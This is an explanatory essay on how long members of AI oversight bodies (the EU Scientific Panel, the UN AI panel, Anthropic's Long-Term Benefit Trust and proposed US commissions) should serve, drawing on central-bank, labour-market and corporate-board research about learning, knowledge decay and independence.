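# Setting Terms of Office for Bodies That Oversee Fast-Moving AI

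## What terms of office do, and which AI bodies have them

A term of office is the period for which a person holds an official post. Courts, central banks, regulators and advisory councils all have them, and the law or charter that creates the body usually sets them. As well as the length of a term, a drafter has to settle whether members may serve again, whether their terms overlap, who can dismiss them early, and what happens to an empty seat. Together these rules determine who sits on the body in any given year and what members stand to lose by making an unpopular decision.

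Bodies that oversee artificial intelligence have only recently acquired rules on terms of office. The United Nations General Assembly appointed a scientific panel in February 2026, and the European Union appointed two advisory bodies under its AI Act that June. Since 2023, an outside trust has had power over the board of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. The United States has no federal regulator dedicated to AI, though scholars have begun to outline one.

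Appointment rules are harder to write for AI than for railways or broadcasting because AI changes so quickly. Members' technical knowledge can become outdated within a single term, and when members leave, the body loses what they learned about the job. Members who cannot be removed may stay long after they stop being useful. Members may also come to serve the industry or the government of the day. A rule that guards against one of these dangers often makes another worse.

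### What a fixed term is for

A *fixed term* is a period of office that a law or charter sets in advance, such as five years from the day of appointment. It serves several purposes.

A fixed term gives independence. A commissioner who is appointed until 2031 and cannot be dismissed for an unwelcome vote can refuse a minister or a company in 2028 without losing the job. A fixed term also gives accountability, because its end is a routine occasion to review the member's performance, even if there has been no scandal. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that Anthropic's trustees serve one year at a time so that their peers re-evaluate them often.

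Terms of office are also meant to provide continuity. Members who serve longer than the government that chose them can finish an investigation that began before an election. Fixed terms also ensure that every seat eventually opens to someone with newer knowledge.

Long terms favour independence and continuity, while short ones favour accountability and renewal. No length fully serves all four purposes, so most designs use the other rules to offset the drawbacks of the length chosen. A short term also protects a member's independence less than it seems to if the member wants reappointment, because they then have a reason to please whoever grants it.

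### The vocabulary

If a government appoints all five members of an AI commission to five-year terms on the same day, it has made a *single-cohort appointment*, and all five terms end together. If the drafters instead arrange for one seat to fall vacant each year, they have used *staggering*. Anthropic's corporate board, which is separate from its trust, may one day have staggered terms. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, the board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms once most of the company's co-founders have left and their special voting shares no longer exist.

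The *turnover share* is the fraction of seats that one government fills while in office. If seats open at even intervals and nobody leaves early, it is roughly the government's years in office divided by the length of the term. On the staggered commission, a government that lasts four years fills four of the five seats, or 80 percent. If the terms were ten years, with a seat opening every second year, the same government would fill two seats, or 40 percent. With single-cohort appointment, it fills all the seats or none, depending on whether the terms end while it is in office.

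If a member resigns two years into a five-year term, the replacement in many bodies serves only the remaining three years, called the *unexpired term*. A *holdover* rule lets a member whose term has ended stay until a successor arrives. For example, a member whose term ended in June may stay until the new appointee starts in November.

Under *removal for cause*, whoever holds the power to dismiss must point to a stated reason such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Under *removal at will*, no reason is needed, so a president can dismiss a commissioner over a vote the president dislikes. If the appointing authority can dismiss members at will, a five-year term sets only the latest date they will leave.

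Members bring or acquire two kinds of knowledge. *Frontier knowledge* is understanding of current AI systems and methods, such as how this year's models behave when they detect that someone is testing them. It goes out of date quickly. *Institutional knowledge* is understanding of the body's law, procedures, past decisions and regulated firms, and it builds up in office. For example, a member may remember why the commission dropped a similar case four years ago, which a newcomer from a research laboratory would not know.

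The last two definitions cover ways a body can fail. *Capture* means that a body has come to serve the firms it oversees, or another outside interest, instead of the public. For example, members might approve every model a company submits because they now see risk as the company does. *Entrenchment* means that members or their views stay in power after the reasons for appointing them have gone. A chair chosen for expertise in one generation of systems, for instance, might still steer policy three generations later.

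The *revolving door* is the movement of people between an oversight body and the firms it oversees. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee of Anthropic's trust in January 2026 and left later that year when Anthropic hired him as its chief global affairs officer. The move doesn't prove capture, but it shows how quickly someone can go from overseeing a company to working for it.

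### Members who decide, advisers and staff

The same term length does different work in different posts, and people who compare AI bodies often compare posts that have little in common.

Some members cast binding votes on matters such as a licence, a fine or an appointment. Anthropic's trustees are a private example. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as generally able to elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board. Rules on terms and dismissal matter most for these posts, because anyone who wants to influence such a body has good reason to care who sits on it and when seats open.

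Expert advisers can influence decisions but don't have the final word. The EU's Scientific Panel, for example, advises the AI Office, the European Commission's AI enforcement unit. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a simple majority of the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. This is a formal warning that the AI Office must consider. A panel member in charge of a task can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, if a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it may refuse. A government that dislikes such a panel's advice rarely needs to dismiss anyone, because it can ignore the advice.

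Permanent staff usually have employment contracts and no term of office. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, monitors the rules of procedure and processes requests from national authorities. Its officials will still know how the last alert was handled after the present experts leave.

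Advisers tend to be part-time. The Commission pays the panel's experts for the tasks it gives them, and most of them work in universities, so their day jobs help keep their knowledge of frontier AI current. A full-time commissioner who must give up outside work loses that source of knowledge. A two-year advisory term is therefore a poor guide to how long a full-time decision-maker should serve.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Almost every evaluation body in the survey lacked the power to act on its findings, and four in five of the institutions had mandates older than the regulation of general-purpose AI. A public body that can issue binding orders about AI will therefore often be an existing regulator, with appointment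 rules that lawmakers wrote with other industries in mind.

### The AI bodies that exist

The table sets out the rules of five bodies. The rules for the Scientific Panel come from the European Commission's 2025 regulation, while the 2024 AI Act governs the Advisory Forum and the European AI Board. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of the Scientific Panel and the Forum. The UN panel's rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The information on Anthropic's trust comes from the company's own account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

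| Body | Kind of post | Seats | Term | Serving again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Expert advisers | At most 60, all filled | Two years, from June 2026 | Yes, with no limit on renewals; chair and vice-chair once |
| EU Advisory Forum | Advisers from industry, universities and civil society | Appointed members, plus permanent seats for EU agencies and standards bodies | Two years, from June 2026 | Extension of up to four years |
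| European AI Board | National representatives who coordinate and advise | One per member state | Three years | Once; rules for an elected chair still under discussion in November 2025 |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Expert advisers | 40 | Three years, 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 | No rule in the founding resolution |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who elect and remove company directors | Five | One year, as stated in 2023 | Trustees elect their own successors and may re-elect one another |

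All members of the Scientific Panel share a single term, so all sixty seats come up together in mid-2028. The Commission decides for each term how many experts it needs, and the chair's mandate follows the panel's. The Commission may renew as many experts as it likes, which could preserve some continuity, but it has no duty to keep any of them. When it dismisses an expert mid-term, it fills the seat for the rest of that term, normally from a reserve list of qualified applicants who were not chosen in the first selection. The grounds for dismissal are narrow, mainly loss of independence, such as taking a job with an AI developer, and breaches of confidentiality.

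Unlike the expert panels, the Advisory Forum has permanent seats, held by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European standards bodies. Their representatives will change, but the institutions keep their files and other staff, so a new representative from ENISA starts with a briefing from the previous one. Permanent seats provide continuity without entrenching any one person, though they do entrench the institutions.

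Governments hold the seats on the European AI Board, where the EU's national AI regulators meet, and how long a representative actually serves depends on domestic politics as much as on the three-year rule. More than a year after the Act that created the Board came into force, national representatives still had to decide how long an elected chair would serve and how many times the term could be renewed, according to internal documents reported by Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform*.

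The UN panel has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The founding resolution sets rules on nationality (no more than two members may share one) and disclosure of interests, but none on reappointment, staggering, dismissal or vacancies. It says the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a review at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Members could therefore learn whether the panel will continue well over a year before their own terms end, or work through that year without knowing.

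Anthropic's trust has the shortest term in the table but may have the longest-serving member. Neil "Buddy" Shah was one of the five original trustees in 2023, and Reuters still described Shah as chair in October 2026, which would take about three re-elections on one-year terms. Outsiders cannot see how closely the trustees examine each other at each renewal. The trustees must also consult the company's directors and chief executive before choosing a new colleague, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, so the company has a say, but no veto, in who oversees it.

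The one-year figure comes from the company's 2023 announcement. The trust agreement itself was still unpublished in early October 2026, when loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it might contain further rules on choosing trustees. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, however long the trustees' terms are.

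### What the United States has, and two proposals

The United States has a task force. The White House body formally adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Its first step was to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The 120 days are a deadline for the task force's work, not a term of office for its members. Four months of work doesn't require staggered seats, but a permanent successor would need every rule on the drafter's list.

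In September, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposed a permanent body in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. It would have a chair and several members, with five as "a good number". Sunstein argues that a group deliberates better than a single head and brings in more perspectives. The commission would write rules, demand reports from AI companies, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. In principle, Sunstein would make it independent of the president, but the Supreme Court has recently left little room for independent agencies outside the Federal Reserve. The fallback is for the president to promise publicly to remove members only for cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

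Sunstein's sixteen notes, which he offers as preliminary and tentative, don't specify a length of term. The omission matters because a term would be useful even if a president could remove members at will. The schedule of vacancies would not then limit how much of the commission the president could replace, but a term would still set when a member could leave quietly, and a president who dismissed someone two years early would have to do it in public.

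*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an independent body that would ask AI laboratories, and the funds that invest in them, who can stop a dangerous decision. The body would publish a verdict on whether each answer holds up, but would have no power to stop anything itself. Its five to seven members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Their pay would come from a pooled levy, with no contributor giving more than 20 percent. No laboratory or fund under judgement could hold a seat.

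Leaving dismissal to colleagues keeps governments and companies out of it. It also means that if all the members drift in the same direction, nobody can correct the body until their three-year terms end. The term sheet, offered for discussion, does not cover reappointment or staggered terms. Under its sunset clause, the body dissolves if no laboratory or fund has taken part after two years, a year before the first members' terms would end.

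### Why people reach for the Federal Reserve

Discussions of independent AI oversight often refer to central banks, and in the United States to the Federal Reserve. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the seven members of its Board of Governors for staggered 14-year terms, with one term ending every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president fills two of the seven seats in four years, a turnover share of 29 percent, and needs most of a second term to appoint a majority.

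Setting interest rates is technical, and most voters and legislators cannot easily judge a single decision. A rate cut may raise employment within months, while the inflation it causes appears a year or more later. A government facing an election is therefore tempted to cut rates and leave the inflation to its successor. Long, overlapping terms give the decision to people who will still be in office when the inflation appears.

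Much of this also applies to AI. Judging whether a model is safe to release takes expertise that few legislators have. Holding a model back means losing money and prestige right away, while the benefit, if any, is an accident that never happens. Governments that see AI as a race with a rival country have their own reasons to hurry. Anthropic's trust has even appointed a former central banker, Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.

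The first weakness in the comparison with the Federal Reserve is that an AI overseer has no agreed numerical target. Congress gave the Fed a short list of goals, chiefly stable prices and high employment. Official statistics on both come out every month, and the Fed has published its own inflation target of 2 percent. Outsiders can therefore see when the Fed is failing, which makes it easier to accept that they cannot dismiss its governors for it. The EU's Scientific Panel alone covers cyberattacks, misuse, developers' security and the evaluation of models, among other things, and nobody has settled how to weigh these against one another. Protecting AI overseers from dismissal is harder to defend because the public has no plain measure of whether they are doing their job.

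Another difference is that a central bank sets interest rates using price and employment data from the whole economy, while an AI overseer has to learn much of what it knows from the companies it oversees. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a supervisor placed inside a laboratory would depend on that laboratory for access, and that people able to do the work have often worked for a laboratory or will later. They find a closer model in bank supervision, where inspectors examine individual firms. But bank supervisors can still fail to act, and no rule about terms can make them. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, yet it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

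The largest difference between setting interest rates and overseeing AI is how long knowledge lasts. Research on the Great Depression helped Bernanke respond to the 2008 financial crisis, although the events it covered were more than seventy years old. AI overseers have no comparable research to draw on. A member whose 14-year term ended this month would have been chosen in December 2012, a few months after the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and more than four years before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The EU's Scientific Panel had been in office for little more than four months when it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission. The argument for shielding overseers from political pressure may well apply to AI too, but a 14-year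 term does not suit AI oversight unless some other part of the design keeps members' knowledge current.

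## How quickly members learn the job and how quickly their knowledge ages

A 14-year term would be easier to defend if members needed ten years to master the job, but harder if most of what they knew on arrival were useless after two. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people who oversee AI learn the job or how quickly their knowledge ages, because the bodies are too new. The EU's Scientific Panel and the UN panel both took office in 2026, and no member of either has completed a term. Drafters therefore have to borrow figures from other jobs, the closest being those of central bankers, computing workers and company directors. Researchers have measured how fast AI models change, but the people who oversee those models may fall behind at a different rate.

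### Learning in office

The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee votes on the UK interest rate, which provides an unusually good record of newcomers at work. In *First Impressions Matter*, Hansen and McMahon (2016) studied 1,246 votes that 27 members cast at 142 monthly meetings between June 1997 and March 2009, when most members served renewable three-year terms. They treated each meeting as a choice between a higher rate and a lower one, and compared members' votes in their first 18 meetings with their later votes. They controlled for each member's general leaning and for the circumstances of each meeting, so a change in the economy can't explain the results.

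Experienced members were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher rate. Most of that shift came after the first year, and members' votes changed little after the second and third. Experienced members were also 16 points more likely to vote against the majority. Dissent rose after one year and again after two.

Hansen and McMahon tested the explanation that newcomers take about a year to learn the job, and found little support for it. In their model, each member forms a private impression of whether the economy is inflationary, combines it with the data everyone has, and votes for the higher interest rate if the evidence passes a personal threshold. They use the voting record to estimate separately how accurate the impressions are and how high the threshold is.

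Experienced members were about as accurate as newcomers. On a scale where an inflationary and a non-inflationary economy are one unit apart, the typical error was 0.40 for newcomers and 0.41 for experienced members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But experienced members had to be much surer that the economy was inflationary before they voted for the higher rate. They waited until they thought this was about 76 percent likely, compared with about 47 percent for newcomers.

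Hansen and McMahon explain the change as signalling. The public doesn't yet know how seriously a new member takes inflation, and expecting more inflation is likely to cause it. New members therefore vote more toughly than they otherwise would, to earn a reputation for taking inflation seriously, and relax once they have it. The members most tolerant of inflation changed the most, as the theory predicts. Members close to the end of a term voted no differently, so the prospect of leaving doesn't explain the shift. *First impressions matter*, an earlier version of the research published in 2011, also found no evidence of capture by industry.

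The same thing could happen on an AI commission. Hansen and McMahon suggest that new financial regulators could take a hard line early on to discourage bad behaviour by banks. If AI commissioners did the same, they would look stricter in their first year than they really are. New members could also start out lenient. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015), in *Mark Carney and first impressions in monetary policy*, point out that when a central bank wants people to expect more inflation, newcomers have a reason to start soft and toughen up later. An AI overseer who wanted to reassure companies might do the same.

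Early strictness had a benefit in the Bank's case. Hansen and McMahon simulated one committee whose newcomers signal through strict early votes and another whose newcomers vote like experienced members. Over five years, the first averaged 4.0 wrong decisions and the second 6.3. They conclude that such a committee should have regular turnover and publish individual votes. The size of the benefit depends on their model and on how reputation works in monetary policy, where expecting inflation helps cause it.

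Johnson, Ellis and Kotenko, whose work Hansen and McMahon discuss, found a different pattern from the Bank's at the Federal Reserve, where presidents of the regional banks took a harder line on inflation towards the end of their service. They attributed this to the chair's pressure for consensus, which made newer presidents less willing to express their real views. Members of an AI body with a dominant chair might also take years to disagree in public, however much they know.

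The finding that members' accuracy didn't improve has limits too. Members of the Bank's committee are specialists in economics when they join, and the Bank's staff prepare forecasts for them. The comparison also treats the first 18 meetings as a single period, so any improvement in the first three months would barely show. And it measures how well members read the economy, while an AI commissioner would have to learn a new statute, the body's procedures and the workings of several secretive companies. One year is a reasonable estimate of how long newcomers take to settle into a pattern of voting, but it is probably too short for them to acquire institutional knowledge.

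### How technical skills age

The closest measured comparison for frontier knowledge is with people who work in computing. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, analysed almost 23 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, comparing advertisements from the same employer for the same job in the same city. They counted a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements mentioned it in 2019 and it was either absent in 2007 or had become at least 20 times as common. They counted a skill as old if at least 1,000 advertisements mentioned it in 2007 and it had since vanished or become at most a fifth as common.

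In 2019, 47 percent of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 percent in education, law and social services. About 16 percent of the computing advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Adobe Flash was one of the obsolete skills, and Python was among the fastest growing.

In computing and engineering, employers asked for new skills in about 41 percent of job advertisements, whether the position was for a beginner or for someone with at least 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29 percent for beginners to 24 percent for people with four or more years' experience.

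Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. In a simplified form, a worker's earnings in year *t* are

*w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1) × *a*) × (1 − *d*)^(*t* − 1)

where *w* is the rate of pay in that career, *H* is what the worker learned before starting, *a* is what the worker learns each year on the job, and *d* is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The middle part grows with experience, and the last part shrinks. If a tenth of the tasks are new each year, the last part is down to 59 percent after five years, and the worker must have learned a lot in the meantime just to stay level. In a job that changes by 1 percent a year, it is still at 95 percent, and experience pays.

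Actual earnings fit this picture. Graduates of other subjects who took technical jobs at first earned nearly 40 percent more than comparable graduates, but within a decade that premium had fallen to 20 percent. Computer science and engineering graduates, as a group, earned about 45 percent more than other graduates early on and 33 percent more at age 50. The most able people also tended to leave technical jobs. Those who scored well above average on an aptitude test were more likely than others to work in these jobs at 24, but no more likely by 40.

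The premium compares technical workers' earnings with those of other graduates, which also rose with experience, so its fall from 40 to 20 percent doesn't mean that technical knowledge loses half its value in ten years. All the groups earned more as they got older. People also replace skills that become obsolete. Horton and Tambe, whom Deming and Noray cite, studied what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. Demand for the skill collapsed, but Flash programmers' pay didn't suffer, because they quickly learned other skills.

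Those programmers had a strong incentive to learn and worked among people using the newer tools, and an overseer may have neither advantage. A full-time commissioner who has given up outside work and cannot lose the job could fall behind faster than an employed programmer, unless the body trains its members.

The data also stop in 2019, before the current generation of AI systems. The share of advertisements for technical jobs that asked for machine learning or AI skills rose from 3.9 percent in 2007 to 20.4 percent in 2019. Computing as a whole has probably changed more slowly than AI, so detailed knowledge of AI systems likely stays useful for less than a decade.

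### How much AI changes during a term

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines AI models' scores on many tests into one scale of general capability. In its data up to 1 September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace for earlier kinds of model was about 6 points a year.

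In 2023, the original GPT-4 scored about 13 points higher on the index than that summer's version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model that many people used at the time. At the recent pace, the best models gain slightly more than that every year.

| Length of term | Rise in the best score at 6 points a year | Rise at 14 points a year | A member whose term ends in December 2026 took office |
|---|---|---|---|
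| Two years | 12 | 28 | In the month OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model |
| Five years | 30 | 70 | Almost a year before ChatGPT |
| Fourteen years | 84 | 196 | A few months after AlexNet |

The two-year row is the most reliable, because the fast trend has lasted about that long. Seventy points is slightly more than the gap between the smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, and Claude Fable 5, which held the record in Epoch AI's September data. The 14-year figure at the faster pace is larger than the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the dataset, so it is best taken as a sign that nobody can forecast that far ahead.

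The pace of AI progress has increased within the length of an ordinary term. Epoch AI estimated that progress on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. It found a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent in October 2024, in data from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. By the first estimate, a member who served from 2024 to 2026 would have had about twice as much to keep up with as one who served from 2022 to 2024.

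The leading model also changes more often than it used to. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record, roughly one every seven or eight weeks. A body that meets four times a year would usually find a different model in the lead at each meeting.

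An overseer's knowledge doesn't become obsolete as fast as AI models' test scores rise. Someone who understands how to design a fair test, or why companies under-report problems, can use that knowledge on next year's model. A new kind of system makes knowledge outdated more than a gain of a few points on a test does. An expert appointed in the summer of 2024 would have known nothing about how reasoning models behave, because none was on the market. By the spring of 2025, Epoch AI was classing every newly released model as a reasoning model. Within a year of appointment, that expert would have had to learn about reasoning models or rely on colleagues who already had.

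### When long experience misleads

Members can also hold on to beliefs that were reasonable when they formed them. Central bankers are a hard test of this because they are highly trained and see the same data. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, 2020) examines whether members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee were still influenced in their judgement by the inflation they had lived through.

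For each member, the researchers calculated the forecast someone would make based only on inflation during their own lifetime, with recent years counting for more. They compared this with the forecasts that members submitted for reports to Congress between 1992 and 2004. The Fed's staff had given every member the same forecast. On average, members' own forecasts put about 37 percent of the weight on lifetime experience and 63 percent on the staff's figure. Some versions of the test gave experience more weight.

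The habit had drawbacks. Romer and Romer, whose work Malmendier and colleagues build on, had already shown that departing from the staff forecast made members' forecasts less accurate. In votes from 1951 to 2014, Malmendier and colleagues found that a member whose experience implied noticeably higher inflation than colleagues' did (by one standard deviation) was about a third more likely to dissent in favour of tighter policy and about a third less likely to dissent in favour of looser policy. Malmendier and colleagues roughly calculate that a committee relying only on the staff's forecast would have set interest rates half a percentage point to a full point lower in the 2000s.

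In their model, older people also change their minds more slowly. The weight a person gives to a surprise is about three divided by the number of quarters they have lived. That comes to 2.2 percent for a 35-year-old and 1.1 percent for a 70-year-old, so the same surprise moves the younger person twice as far.

This research concerns experience over a whole lifetime, and time in office is only a small part of that. Short terms wouldn't help much if each new member came from the same generation as the last and had seen the same things, though long terms do keep one generation's outlook in place for longer. In AI, someone who spent twenty years watching bold predictions fail might underestimate a run of rapid progress, while someone who entered the field in 2023 might assume that rapid progress never stops. No one has tested either possibility, but the Fed's experience is a reason to want both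 kinds of member on the same body.

Company boards provide the most direct evidence on length of service. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) compared the value of 2,222 large and medium-sized US companies between 1998 and 2010 with the average time their outside directors had served. Value rose with average service up to about ten years and then fell. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and decisions on chief executives' pay followed the same pattern. Huang and Hilary attribute this to directors learning about the company at first and later losing their independence from its managers.

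The effect is small. When a board's average service rose from five years to seven, the company's value relative to its assets rose by just over 1 percent. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a struggling company may keep its old directors because it can't attract new ones. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at 151 sudden deaths of outside directors, which no company plans. If the death moved the board's average further from the best level, the share price fell by 1.4 percent over three days, compared with what investors would otherwise have expected. If it moved the average closer, the price rose by 1 percent. This is good evidence that length of service itself matters.

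Boards with little experience did worse only in companies that outsiders found hard to understand, judging by how few analysts followed them and how much the analysts' forecasts differed or missed. AI developers are probably hard to understand too, which is a reason to give overseers more time. Long service generally did more damage where the chief executive was powerful, such as a founder or board chair. That result applies most closely to a body like Anthropic's trust, whose members deal with a single company and its founders year after year. Members of a public commission that oversees many companies have less reason to grow close to any one of them.

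Auditors, who inspect a company from outside, may be a better comparison than directors. Several studies that Huang and Hilary cite found that audits improve during an auditor's first years with a client and later get worse, though older studies found that they only improve or only decline. Some countries' rules treat directors' long service as a threat to independence. The UK's corporate governance code calls for a company to explain why a director who has served more than nine years still counts as independent, and in France directors lose that status after 12 years.

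The ten-year peak refers to the average time that current directors have served so far, so it doesn't mean that ten-year terms are best. If seats fall vacant at even intervals and everyone serves a full term, that average is about half the length of a term. An average of ten years would then need terms of about twenty, and the Federal Reserve's 14-year terms would produce an average of about seven.

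The number of meetings members attend may be a better measure of learning than years served. Huang and Hilary note that boards meet four or five times a year, so ten years of service amounts to between 40 and 50 meetings. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which met monthly in the years Hansen and McMahon studied, held that many in about four years. If directors learn mainly by taking part in decisions, a full-time AI commission could perform at its best much sooner than a company board, though Huang and Hilary didn't test this. Technical knowledge goes out of date however seldom a body meets, so members of a part-time panel could fall behind on AI before they had attended enough meetings to learn the job.

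## Choosing the length of a term

The length of a term affects how much members know, how many elections they outlast, and how long a bad appointment lasts. Waller and Walsh (1996), in *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, studied a version of this choice for central bankers. They described a central bank's independence by how partisan its head is and how long the head's term lasts, and asked which length serves the economy best. In their model, a long term reduces the shock of elections, but one that is too long does harm if what society wants changes permanently.

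### How an election becomes a shock

Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (1996), in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited*, give the standard explanation of why an election can disturb an economy. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, and output rises. If prices rise more slowly, labour becomes expensive and output falls.

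Suppose two parties compete for office and the winner controls inflation. Each party tries to minimise

(*y* − *g*)² + *τ* × *π*²

where *y* is output compared with its normal level, *g* is the higher level the party would like, *π* is inflation and *τ* measures how much the party dislikes inflation. To put illustrative numbers on it, give both parties a *g* of 4 percent, and set *τ* at 1 for a relaxed party and 4 for a strict one. When everyone knows which party is in power, inflation settles at *g*/*τ*, which is 4 percent under the relaxed party and 1 percent under the strict one.

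In the model, wages agreed just before an election with even odds rise by about 2.2 percent. If the relaxed party wins, it chooses inflation of about 3.1 percent, and output runs 0.9 percent above normal. If the strict party wins, it chooses inflation of about 1.2 percent, and output falls to 0.9 percent below normal. The economy was in the same state before either result, and the boom or recession came from people having to agree on wages before they knew who would win.

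If a central banker whose term runs past the election controls inflation, wage-setters know the banker's outlook and know the banker will stay in office whoever wins. On average they then get the inflation they expected, and the election shock disappears. If the banker's term ended at every election, the shock would be just as large as before.

AI developers are in a similar position to the wage-setters. They commit money to data centres and training runs well before they know which rules will apply to the finished model. If every election replaced the whole commission, they would have to guess the winner. Nobody seems to have measured what those guesses cost, so the benefit of long terms is less certain for AI than for inflation.

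### When society changes its mind for good

A central banker who took office when voters would accept some inflation to protect jobs may keep accepting it after voters have stopped. This helps voters if they return to their earlier view within a year or two, but otherwise the mismatch lasts until the term ends. A lasting change can come at any point in a term, so on average half the term remains, which is seven years for a 14-year term and two and a half for a five-year one.

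Waller and Walsh also found that the best term is longer if the banker is "conservative", meaning more averse to inflation than the public is. Such a banker lowers average inflation without necessarily making output more volatile. In a comment on the paper, Lin (1997) objected that the banker's conservatism should not be treated as given. Whoever makes the appointment chooses both the person and the term, so the two choices should be analyzed together. Lin also found that when the banker works under a contract tied to inflation, or under an inflation target, the best degree of conservatism no longer depends on the length of the term.

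Lin's point matters for AI because an AI overseer has no agreed goal. When drafters can write a clear goal into law, they can set the length of a term without worrying much about who will fill the post. Without one, a ten-year term for cautious members is a very different proposal from a ten-year term for enthusiastic members, so drafters cannot judge the length without considering who would serve.

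Most AI bodies are committees, which face the same tension. Lindner (2000), in *Long term appointment of central bankers*, modelled a board whose median member decides policy while voters' views shift over time. In the model, longer terms made the board more moderate but also more likely to depart from what voters currently wanted.

Waller (1998), in *Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board*, was more optimistic. In the model, three members serve overlapping three-period terms, and one party nominates each new member while the other must confirm the choice. If elections are frequent compared with the length of a term, the confirming party can hold out, so the nominating party does best by picking someone who agrees with the existing members. Policy then stays stable, even though both parties act only in their own interest. The result is fragile because it also requires that the parties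 always share power and that their chances of winning elections never change. But when Waller relaxed the assumptions, longer terms or a larger board could usually undo most of the resulting harm.

In Waller's model, though, the parties' aims and the effects of a policy never change, so nothing is lost when each new member thinks like the last. An AI commission that appointed people this way from 2026 would still hold the opinions of 2026 years later.

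### Whether new technology counts as a change of mind

Waller and Walsh had in mind a society whose preferences change. When AI systems change, most people still want roughly the same thing, useful systems that don't cause disasters, but the best way to get it changes. A commissioner who disagrees with the public about how much risk to accept will probably go on disagreeing until the term ends, but one who doesn't understand a new kind of model can study it. On this view, new technology makes a long term harmful only to the extent that members fail to learn about it.

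They may well fail, at least in part, just as Fed policymakers kept relying on the inflation they had lived through. Technical change also seldom reverses. Voters who turn against inflation may relax later, but developers will not return to the systems of 2023, so a member cannot count on the old conditions coming back. New technology can also change what people want. After a serious accident, the public could demand much stricter rules than it did when the members took office, which would match Waller and Walsh's case exactly.

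*The Optimal Length of Political Terms* (Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada, 2020) models elected politicians and comes closer to the problem of ageing knowledge. Office-holders start at their best, and in any period they may suffer a lasting loss of competence or standing. Changing policy also burdens everyone. If it did not, the best term would be as short as possible, because voters could remove a weakened office-holder at once. If policy changes are a burden but competence and voters' views never shift, the best term is endless. When both factors are present, the best length lies in between, and it is shorter when the losses are larger or more likely.

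Gersbach and colleagues also found that bigger swings among voters call for longer terms, which seems to contradict Waller and Walsh's result. The difference depends on whether the swings last. Gersbach and colleagues mainly judge the outcome from the position of a voter who stays midway between the parties, and for that voter a swing is noise that brings a disruptive change of policy. When they let the standard move with the electorate, shorter terms could be better. They also suggest shorter terms for people with no record in office, because the risk of a bad surprise is greater. Many of the technical experts an AI commission needs would fit that description.

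### The lengths countries have chosen

Most central bank laws set a term of middling length. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, compared the laws of 47 of them in *Issues in the Governance of Central Banks* (2009). The laws gave the head of the bank a term of five or six years in 64 percent of cases, seven or eight years in 17 percent, and three or four years in 6 percent. The other 13 percent set no length, and none gave the post for life. Term lengths have hardly changed since. Central Banking's *Governors serve unlimited terms in half of central banks*, drawing on a 2025 survey, puts the average at five years.

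These figures are for the people in charge, so the right comparison at the Federal Reserve is the chair, who serves a four-year term in that role within a 14-year term as a governor. An AI commission could use the same arrangement, which would let a government choose a new chair fairly often while members kept their longer terms.

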